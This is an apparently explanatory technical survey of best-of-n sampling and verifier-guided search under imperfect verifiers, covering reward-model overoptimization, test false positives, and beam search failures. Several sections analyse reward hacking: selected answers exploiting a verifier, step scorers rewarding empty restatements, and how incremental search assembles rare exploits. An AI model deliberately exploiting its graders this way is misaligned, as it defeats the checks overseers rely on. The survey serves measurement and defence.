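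| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.16 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 3.63 | 0.56 |

The winner's true quality peaks at about 32 candidates. By 4,096, it has lost half of the gain, while the winner's score has risen by three-quarters. Yet the correlation between score and quality across all candidates is 0.94, well above that of any judge in Landesberg's comparison. This high correlation doesn't prevent the decline because most candidates have an x between −2 and 2, where the verifier is nearly right.

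For answers that are simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. What happens at large n depends on which group's scores reach further up. If both groups have normal scores, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

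n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)],

where μ is the average score of each group and σ its standard deviation. This is a rough guide to where the trouble starts, and the accuracy curve may peak somewhere else.

The formula is very sensitive to the spreads. If right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 catch up at about 7 candidates. With a standard deviation of 1.25, they catch up at about 3,000. A team that estimates the spreads from a few dozen labelled answers could easily confuse these two cases.

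### The measurements by Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used the labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with one of these smaller models as the verifier and recorded the gold reward of each selected answer.

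The gold reward rose and then fell, while the verifier's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial slope and β determines how quickly the gain erodes. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted new results well for n up to 60,000.

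Past the peak, true quality falls slowly as candidates are added, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose the peak is at d = 2, which is about 150 candidates. According to the formula, best-of-1,000 still has 95% of the peak gain and best-of-60,000 has 66%. The gain would disappear entirely at about 24 million candidates.

In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, ordinary regression to the mean lowers α, because part of every high score is luck. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the verifier's training data, such as very long ones, where the link between score and quality weakens. The thoroughness example gives a curve of nearly the same form because the winner's x grows roughly in proportion to d, and the penalty grows with the square of x. Kwa and colleagues also think dependence between error and quality is the most likely explanation for the fall,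 because the reward models they tested had light tails.

Larger reward models did better. Both coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, and β shrank, which delays the fall in gold reward. More training data also gave higher gold rewards and a smaller decline, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't. Using a larger model to write the answers barely changed the turning point, although the larger model had less to gain from selection.

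The smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner at n = 10 was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was one about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The experiment measured how far one reward model diverges from another, and people might have judged the winners differently.

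### What later studies confirmed and qualified

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates. It focused on the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest verifier, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. Returns diminish fast under both forms. With the square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the value only from 2.5 to 3.6.

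The same paper shows that, in an idealized model with normally distributed quality, the gain is at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more selection cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers.

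Overoptimization also occurs outside best-of-n. Gao and colleagues also measured it in reinforcement learning, where the curve is slightly different, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this same curve fits training methods that have no separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Gui and colleagues found that true quality rarely fell as candidates were added, across 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model and with 32 candidates per question. All the falls were in code generation. They also tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems with 256 candidates each. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, no curve had a statistically supported fall. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers, accuracy on the harder set peaked at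 4 candidates and had dropped six percentage points by 256.

### A robot that chooses among 75 actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed n short sequences of actions. A verifier simulated each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The arm carried out the beginning of the highest-scoring sequence, and then the process repeated. One attempt at a task could include 40 of these selections.

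The 60 cases were 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten attempts at each case. Khattar and colleagues built three faulty verifiers by adding random errors of about 10 centimetres to predicted object positions, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The perfect verifier used the same simulator as the test. Safe completion means the arm finished the task without breaking a safety rule, such as not touching a simulated human hand.

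| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Three faulty verifiers together | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier still helped, with about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. Each figure for a single verifier comes from 600 attempts and has a 90% interval of about ±3 percentage points, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

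In some groups of tasks, however, results worsened as n increased. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion of the hardest tasks near a person fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. When object positions were wrong, the arm safely handed over a soda can in five of ten attempts at n = 5 and in one of ten at n = 75. When the arm responded too weakly, violations while placing a banana rose from four in ten attempts at n = 5 to eight in ten at n = 50.

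Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, so the size of the falls is subject to selection bias. When they extended the comparison for the tasks near a person to 18 attempts per case, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the verifier's average score in that group also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so this was not the usual pattern, in which the score rises while quality falls. A frying-pan task fits that pattern better, since its winning score rose from 0.119 at n = 5 to 0.196 at n = 75, while the score of the same actions in the correct simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never completed this task with the faulty verifier, but always did with the perfect one.

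Individual action choices suggest how larger searches did harm. Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from the runs with wrong object positions, allowing only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. This rule chose an unsafe action 95 times at n = 5 and 161 times at n = 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions left out at n = 5 because no candidate looked safe. The other two verifiers had a similar problem under the ordinary rule, where unsafe actions that looked safe roughly tripled between n = 5 and n = 75.

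An average over all 60 cases would have hidden these falls. A developer who saw only the rise from 43.8% to 47.0% might reasonably have chosen n = 75 for every task.

### How far off a judge can be

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) derives the best number of samples in a setting simple enough to solve with algebra. The correct answer to each question is a number, and the answering model's guesses are normally distributed around a slightly wrong value. The judge gives higher scores to guesses closer to its own target number.

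If the judge's target is close enough to the truth, more samples always reduce the error. With best-of-n, when the target matches the truth exactly, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n². If the target is too far from the truth, the error can fall at first and then rise, so the best number of samples is finite.

Suppose the truth is 0, the guesses average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's target is −1.5. The average squared error is 2.0 with one guess, 0.5 with four and about 0.8 with sixteen, and it approaches 2.25 as the number of guesses grows. Adding guesses first moves the selected answer towards the truth, then past it towards the judge's target.

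Halder and Pehlevan also study softer selection, in which the highest score is the likeliest to win but does not always do so. Their approximate formula for the best number of samples is

(4/3) · t* / (t* − t),

where t measures how soft the selection is and t* is a threshold that depends on where the truth and the judge's target lie relative to the guesses. As t approaches t*, the best number grows without limit, and above t* extra samples always help. The formula holds only when selection is quite soft and the judge's target is far from the guesses.

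They then checked the prediction with Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering GSM8K questions and Mistral-7B-Instruct judging the answers with a deliberately simple prompt. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples, as predicted. This supports the shape of the curve but not the formula's exact numbers, because a language model's judgments are not distances from a target.

### Plotting score and quality against n

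Developers rarely know the error structure of their verifier, but they can measure its effect on a labelled sample:

1. For each of many questions, draw as many candidates as the largest n under consideration, then score and label all of them.
2. For each smaller n, calculate the winner's average score and average true quality over every possible group of n candidates from the same question.
3. Average over the questions and plot both curves against n, with n on a logarithmic scale.

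The second step needs no extra sampling. If a question has m candidates with different scores, ranked from lowest to highest, the one at rank r wins C(r − 1, n − 1) of the C(m, n) possible groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the four answers to 48 + 37 + 26, the result is:

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
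| 2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0 |

The same pattern across several hundred questions would be good evidence of a turning point, though a result on one question proves nothing about a verifier. The shape of the quality curve narrows down the cause.

| True quality as n grows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising, more slowly than the score | Light-tailed errors of similar size for all answers | Add candidates while the gain is worth the cost |
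| Rises, then levels off | Laplace-like errors, or wrong answers that score as high as right ones | Stop where the curve flattens |
| Rises, then falls back towards its starting level | Rare, huge errors unrelated to quality | Keep n near the peak |
| Rises, then falls below its starting level | Larger errors on bad answers, or exploits among the top scores | Keep n near the peak and read the winners beyond it |
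| Falls from the start | Worse answers usually outscore better ones | Do not select with this verifier |
| Falls, then rises | Poor ranking of ordinary answers, but reliable top scores | Use a large n or none |

The curve of true quality against the number of candidates shows whether adding candidates raises or lowers it. The gap between this curve and the verifier-score curve is a worse guide, because it depends on the verifier's scale and can widen even when every extra candidate improves quality.

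Each type of task needs its own plot, for the reason the robot study illustrates, and each plot needs enough questions. At the largest n, a single candidate per question determines the result, so with 100 questions the standard error of the accuracy can be as high as five percentage points. The highest point on a noisy curve is also likely to overestimate true quality, which is the optimizer's curse applied to the choice of n. Gui and colleagues address this by choosing the limit on n with half of the data and measuring its benefit on the other half.

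The curve does not predict quality at values of n larger than those tested. Gui and colleagues prove that a finite pool of candidates cannot guarantee that quality will keep rising once n exceeds the pool's size. A team that has tested 64 candidates and wants to use 1,000 needs a larger labelled sample first.

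## Filtering with pass/fail tests that accept some wrong answers

A set of unit tests usually gives only two scores, pass and fail, so the scores have no upper tail. The usual procedure is to draw candidates until one passes and return it. If the tests accept some wrong answers, the accuracy of the returned answer has a limit that more sampling cannot raise.

### The ceiling

Let p be the chance that a sample is right and f the chance that a wrong sample passes. Suppose for now that every right answer passes. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, about 200 of every 1,000 samples are right, and all of them pass. Of the 800 wrong samples, 80 pass. An answer that passes is therefore right 200 times out of 280, or 71% of the time. In general,

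accuracy of an accepted answer = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

On a harder problem with p = 0.05, the same tests accept 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* to argue against the idea that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. Each draw is independent, so earlier failures do not change the next candidate's chance of being right. In the example with p = 0.2, the first candidate to pass is right 71% of the time whether it is the second draw or the two-hundredth. Collecting several passing candidates does not help either, because the tests provide no basis for choosing among them.

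Extra attempts only make it more likely that some answer passes. If the program stops after N failed attempts, it returns a right answer with probability 0.71 × (1 − 0.72^N), where 0.71 is the chance that a passing answer is right and 0.72 is the chance that one sample fails the test. Iyengar (2026) proves the general version of this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | Nothing passes | Right answer with perfect tests |
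|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| 4 | 52% | 21% | 27% | 59% |
| 16 | 71% | 28% | 0.5% | 97% |
| No limit | 71% | 29% | 0% | 100% |

A program can therefore stop searching once an answer passes the test, without losing accuracy. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

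The formula is easier to use with odds. Before testing, the odds that a sample is right are p to 1 − p, and a pass multiplies them by 1/f. In the first example, odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4. Harder problems need much stricter tests. For at least 95% of accepted answers to be right, f can be at most 1.3% when p is 0.2, and at most 0.28% when p is 0.05.

### Right answers that fail

Tests also reject some right answers. If a right answer passes with probability r, the accuracy of an accepted answer becomes rp / (rp + (1 − p)f), and a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by r/f. In the first example, rejecting a fifth of the right answers lowers the accuracy from 71% to 67% and raises the average number of attempts from 3.6 to 4.2. If the tests accept no wrong answers, false rejections only add attempts, unless the tests reject every right answer to a problem.

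Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found a similar asymmetry when dividing a fixed number of attempts among many problems. The gain from dividing them well remained at a false-rejection rate of 20% but almost disappeared at a false-acceptance rate (f) of 5%. Bae concludes that f must be well below the model's success rate. When the two are equal and small, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

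False rejections are common. When Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, the tests rejected at least one solution for 35 of 122 problems. Some of these problems have several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own benchmark's checkers, of which 24 were false negatives and two were false positives. That count may understate the false positives, because a wrongly accepted answer, unlike a wrongly rejected one, doesn't prompt anyone to investigate.

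False rejections do the most harm when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on a software agent, filtering a single attempt with a language-model verifier cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Problems of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p overestimates the ceiling. Suppose f is 0.1 for every problem, while p is 0.38 for half of them and 0.02 for the other half, for an average of 0.2. The ceilings for the two halves are 86% and 17%, which average 51%, but putting the average p into the formula gives 71%.

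The accuracy of an accepted answer now also depends on how many attempts it took. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 71% are right. Easy problems soon get a passing answer and drop out, so later passes come mostly from hard problems. An answer that first passes on the tenth attempt is right only 21% of the time. Allowing unlimited attempts instead of one raises the share of problems with a right accepted answer from 20% to 51%, and the share with a wrong one from 8% to 49%.

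Real problems vary in difficulty at least this much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, according to Iyengar. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The effect also appears in Hou's experiment, where a grader with some of its verdicts flipped chose among 32 answers. There, f is the share of verdicts flipped, r is 1 − f, and p averages 20.9%.

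| Verdicts flipped | Ceiling calculated from the average p | Measured accuracy, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 70% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 38% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21% | 21.1% |

In the top row, the shortfall comes from questions with no right answer among the 32. In the next two rows, the main cause is probably unequal difficulty. When half of the verdicts are flipped, r equals f, so a pass carries no information.

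Choosing answers with Hou's format check worked no better than choosing at random because nearly every answer passed. In a separate test with the same prompt, 94.2% of the model's answers had the required format, including essentially all of the correct answers and 93% of the wrong ones. Passing the check therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.08.

In Hou's experiments, a noisy verifier did less damage in training than in selection. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, training kept 91% and 106% of its normal gain in two runs, while selection kept 57%. Training averages over many verdicts, but selection depends on the few candidates that pass. A learned verifier with systematic errors could behave differently.

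### Weaker models and their false positives

Stroebl and colleagues tested their argument on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming tasks. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether a passing program was correct. For most models, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

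Models that were weaker on single attempts had a larger share of programs that failed the extended tests after passing the original ones. The relationship was roughly linear across several model families. For some weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single untested attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let these models match its accuracy. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

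One false positive was a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The term "false-positive rate" can refer to two different quantities here. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar used their published programs to measure f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises as models improve, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

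A strong model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often than a weak model's, yet its accepted answers can still be more reliable, because it writes few wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Accepted answers are then right 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. Iyengar's figures suggest a simpler explanation: right answers are rare among a weak model's samples.

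Weak models' mistakes are easier to catch. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that wrong programs from two small models tended to fail on many inputs rather than only on unusual ones, so almost any test would expose them. A team that switches to a stronger model should therefore measure f again, because the old figure is probably too low.

If the verifier gives scores, the team can also raise the score needed to pass. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from the stronger Llama more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each Llama so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did. *ROC-N-Reroll* proves that the verifier's trade-off between accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones determines the accuracy of both this kind of filtering and best-of-n.

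### When a wrong answer has a cost

The analysis so far has counted a wrong answer the same as no answer, but code that passes its tests and contains a hidden bug can be worse than no code. Stroebl and colleagues therefore scored each right answer as 1 and no answer as 0, and gave each accepted wrong answer a penalty between 0 and 8. They assigned no penalty to sampling and allowed up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task.

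The best limit on attempts was often below ten. At a cost of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. At high enough costs, it was zero. But at low costs, it was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, which the researchers could not explain.

Limiting the number of attempts helps only because repeated failure suggests that a problem is hard. If all problems were equally hard, every attempt would have the same expected value, p − c(1 − p)f, where p is the probability that an attempt is correct, f is the probability that a wrong answer passes, and c is the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. The best policy would then be to continue until an answer passes if this value is positive, and never to start if it is negative.

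The figures that Stroebl and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval provide a worked example. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have p = 0.87, while hard tasks make up 42% and have p = 0.13. For both, f is 0.25 and every right answer passes.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average value, cost 1 | Average value, cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.449 | 0.118 |
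| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.472 | −0.043 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.461 | −0.171 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 0.445 | −0.313 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.432 | −0.419 |

The best limit is two attempts when the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is 1, and one attempt when it is 4. A single failure raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and on a hard task each attempt is more likely to produce a wrong answer that passes (22%) than a right one (13%). If the penalty is more than about 5.1, even the first attempt is not worth making.

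### Better tests raise the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the tests, so a natural response to Stroebl and colleagues is to improve the tests. With p = 0.05, cutting f from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 34% to 72%. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) found that adding model-written tests consistently improved best-of-n on code, and helped most with weaker models and harder problems.

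The gains from adding tests shrink quickly if the new tests resemble the old ones. In *MIST-RL* (2026), a model wrote 20 tests for each HumanEval+ problem. The first five or so found more than 85% of the faults caught by all 20, and about 60% of the later checks covered code that earlier tests had already checked thoroughly. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), doubling the number of tests from a base level brought the largest improvement, and further gains were generally slowing between three and five times that level.

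Choosing tests well can matter more than adding more of them. *ACES* (2026) weights each test by how consistent it is with the others. On every benchmark, 100 tests weighted this way selected better programs than 500 equally weighted tests. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a system that searches for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. One such input exposed a faulty program that had passed all of a benchmark's own tests.

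Stricter tests can also reject more right answers. A new test raises the ceiling only if it reduces f by a larger factor than r. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added 430,215 correctness tests to a collection of programming problems. They found that a failure on the new tests could come from a bad test, a mislabelled solution or an unsuitable problem. After filtering out these faults, they kept 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

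The same condition applies to adding judges. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the vote accepted more right answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), and final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes often repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by up to 4.8 percentage points.

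### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the usual test compares only the final answer with a reference answer, so a solution can pass with faulty reasoning. This matters if the user wants a valid argument or plans to train another model on the solution. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning, using Llama and Qwen models on problems from MATH, the AIME school competition and the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH.

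Human annotators read each solution step by step and marked it as a false positive if its final answer was right but it skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, miscalculated, or misunderstood a concept or the problem. They ignored slips that did not matter. One solution to an AIME problem gave the answer without the intermediate calculations, and another assumed three values of a function without justification. Wang and colleagues also asked language models to find the flaws, but even GPT-4o did poorly.

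They then increased the number of candidates and used reward models to guide the search or choose the solution. Accuracy generally rose under both automatic and human grading, but a gap remained between the two. The extra samples came from the same model and contained the same kinds of flawed solution, which the reward models did not reliably filter out. Flawed solutions were also more common on harder problem sets, where a model needs more attempts.

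The problem was worse for coverage, which requires only one right final answer among the samples for each question. Under automatic grading, coverage was far higher than best-of-n accuracy. Human grading narrowed the gap considerably, so part of the gain that seemed possible with a better verifier came from lucky or unjustified answers.

How much this matters depends on the problems and the model. Brown and colleagues hand-checked 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found that more than 90% had sound reasoning. On AIME, the small specialist model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share of flawed solutions than the much larger general model Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, and the cost of human grading kept their samples small.

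## Telling an exploit of the verifier from a lucky score

The four answers to 48 + 37 + 26 showed that a lucky score tends to fall when the verifier scores the answer again, while an exploit's score stays high. Removing an exploit requires changing the verifier or the search.

### What a second score can show

In the earlier example of a judge with a noise variance of 40, the best of 16 candidates scores about 78 on average when first judged and about 71 when judged again. One new score is weak evidence about a single answer, since noise alone gives it a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Averaging ten new scores reduces this to 2 points, which is usually small enough to tell a stable 78 from a stable 71. The average should exclude the first score, because the answer was chosen partly for that high score.

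Rescoring can show that a win was luck, but it has two limits. A set of unit tests, or a judge that runs without random sampling, usually returns the same score every time, even when the score is wrong. A score that stays high may also belong to an excellent answer, so it takes other checks to show that the answer exploited the verifier.

### Rare exploits need large searches

The formula for the probability of drawing at least one correct answer also applies to exploits. If a fraction q of the model's answers contain an exploit, n draws include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

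| Share of answers with the exploit | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the exploit always gets the top score, best-of-n also returns it on these shares of questions. If q is 1 in 1,000, a service that answers 10,000 questions would return about 160 exploits at n = 16 and 6,300 at n = 1,000.

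A verifier can therefore do well in a trial with 16 candidates and fail badly with 1,000. Spot checks miss rare exploits too. A developer who reads 200 random answers has an 18% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs once in 1,000, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Best-of-n offers some protection against exploits because, as Wahi points out, it can return only what the original model has sampled. An exploit that the model almost never writes is therefore very unlikely to appear at any practical n.

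### Searches that build on high scores

A search that extends or rewrites its own high-scoring attempts loses most of that protection. Suppose an exploit consists of four unusual steps in a row, and the model takes each one with probability 0.05. About six complete answers in a million contain all four, so 64 complete answers have a 0.04% chance of including the exploit. If the verifier's score rises after each of these steps, a search could instead draw 64 versions of the first step, keep the highest-scoring one, and do the same for each later step. It would write the same 256 steps and complete the exploit 86% of the time.

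The same arithmetic makes such searches attractive for finding right answers. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that sampling step by step with a perfect step verifier can be exponentially faster than drawing complete answers and rejecting the bad ones.

### How beam search loses correct solutions

Beam search with a step verifier is the standard example. With 64 candidates and a beam of eight, it works as follows:

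1. Expand: the model writes 64 possible first steps.
2. Score: the verifier scores each one.
3. Prune: the program keeps the eight with the highest scores and discards the other 56.
4. Repeat: the model writes eight continuations of each survivor, which makes 64 again, and the program scores and prunes until the solutions are complete.

If pruning discards every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, later steps cannot bring one back. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one such partial solution, independently of the other rounds, the chance that one survives is 60% after ten rounds and 36% after twenty. Best-of-n selects only once, when the solutions are complete, so a bad score for an early step cannot stop the model from finishing a correct solution.

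In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They tested two types of verifier, a step scorer and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right final answer. They measured coverage rather than the accuracy of a final selected answer.

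Beam search did better than repeated sampling when each method completed only one solution. On GSM8K, search with the step scorer led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution, but it was behind at 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The comparison gave beam search an advantage, because it wrote eight candidate steps for every solution it kept.

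The gap was widest on the hardest problems, where guided search should be most useful. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome value model, search at 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap there grew to 33 points.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the outcome value model as the verifier, the generator had written valid partial solutions at some step, but the verifier ranked all of them too low to be kept. The rest failed because the generator wrote no valid continuation.

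Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores. At the loosest setting, which comes close to ignoring the verifier, the program kept a valid partial solution more often than when it took the top eight, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two tests with unfamiliar difficulty levels. This is probably because the top eight often resemble one another, so they tend to be wrong together. They measured the method only on individual rounds of selection and did not report whether whole searches solved more problems.

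Coverage also benefits from variety, which beam search reduces by design. A user who sees only one final answer could still be better off with beam search if the verifier is poor at choosing among complete solutions.

### Random selection, backtracking and better step verifiers

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measured the accuracy of the final answer. They tested Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, a small mathematics model, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

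| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% |
| Majority vote over 25 samples, no verifier | 56.2% |
| Beam search with a step scorer | 46.0% |
| The same, with a majority vote over the finished solutions | 57.0% |
| The same, with a predictor of eventual success added | 60.8% |
| Fadeeva and colleagues' method | 63.1% |

Beam search with the step scorer did worse than a single sample. It helped on MATH, where the scorer's training data came from the benchmark's training problems, but it lowered accuracy on the science, common-sense and logic questions. On subsets of 100 questions, its results began to worsen at a beam width of about three on science and five on olympiad mathematics.

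Some of this looks like an exploit. Fadeeva and colleagues note that a step that only restates the problem or lists its constraints contains no mistake, so a step scorer can rate it highly even though it brings the solution no closer. The token counts fit that explanation: beam search generated 19,837 tokens per question when guided by the step scorer, compared with 12,337 when guided by a predictor of eventual success.

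Their own method replaces strict pruning with random acceptance. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with a probability that depends on the step score and the predicted chance of eventual success. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring the better-rated ones. It builds five solutions independently and takes a majority vote. Most of the improvement over ordinary beam search comes from the vote and the second predictor, as the table shows. Random acceptance adds at most 2.3 points, and the 63.1% is the best of four settings, one of which scored 59.5%.

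Backtracking directly addresses the permanence of pruning. Rohatgi and colleagues first show how small verifier errors add up. In a simplified version of their example, a program should write random strings of a's and b's, but the verifier overrates any partial string ending in a by 10%. This raises the share of a's from 50% to 52.4%. The change is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but at 10,000 letters nearly every output contains more a's than a correct program would normally write.

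At each move, their method can either add a step or erase the last one, and it chooses in proportion to weights. The weight of each possible continuation is the model's probability of writing it times its verifier score, and the weight of stepping back is the current partial answer's score. If the current score is 0.6 and the continuations average 0.2, the method steps back with 75% probability. It therefore tends to go back and reconsider a partial answer that scored higher than its continuations.

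Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this stops errors from building up with length if every partial score is within a fixed factor of the truth and an exact check scores the finished answers. If the final check were flawed, backtracking would still lead to exploits of it. The method also needs more computing power, and the number of moves grows roughly as the square of the answer's length. The tests used small tasks, such as matching brackets and writing test cases for a simple Python function. *Visual Attention Reasoning via Hierarchical Search and Self-Verification* describes a simpler form of backtracking, which abandons a faulty path and tries other branches until it finds a satisfactory answer or runs out of budget.

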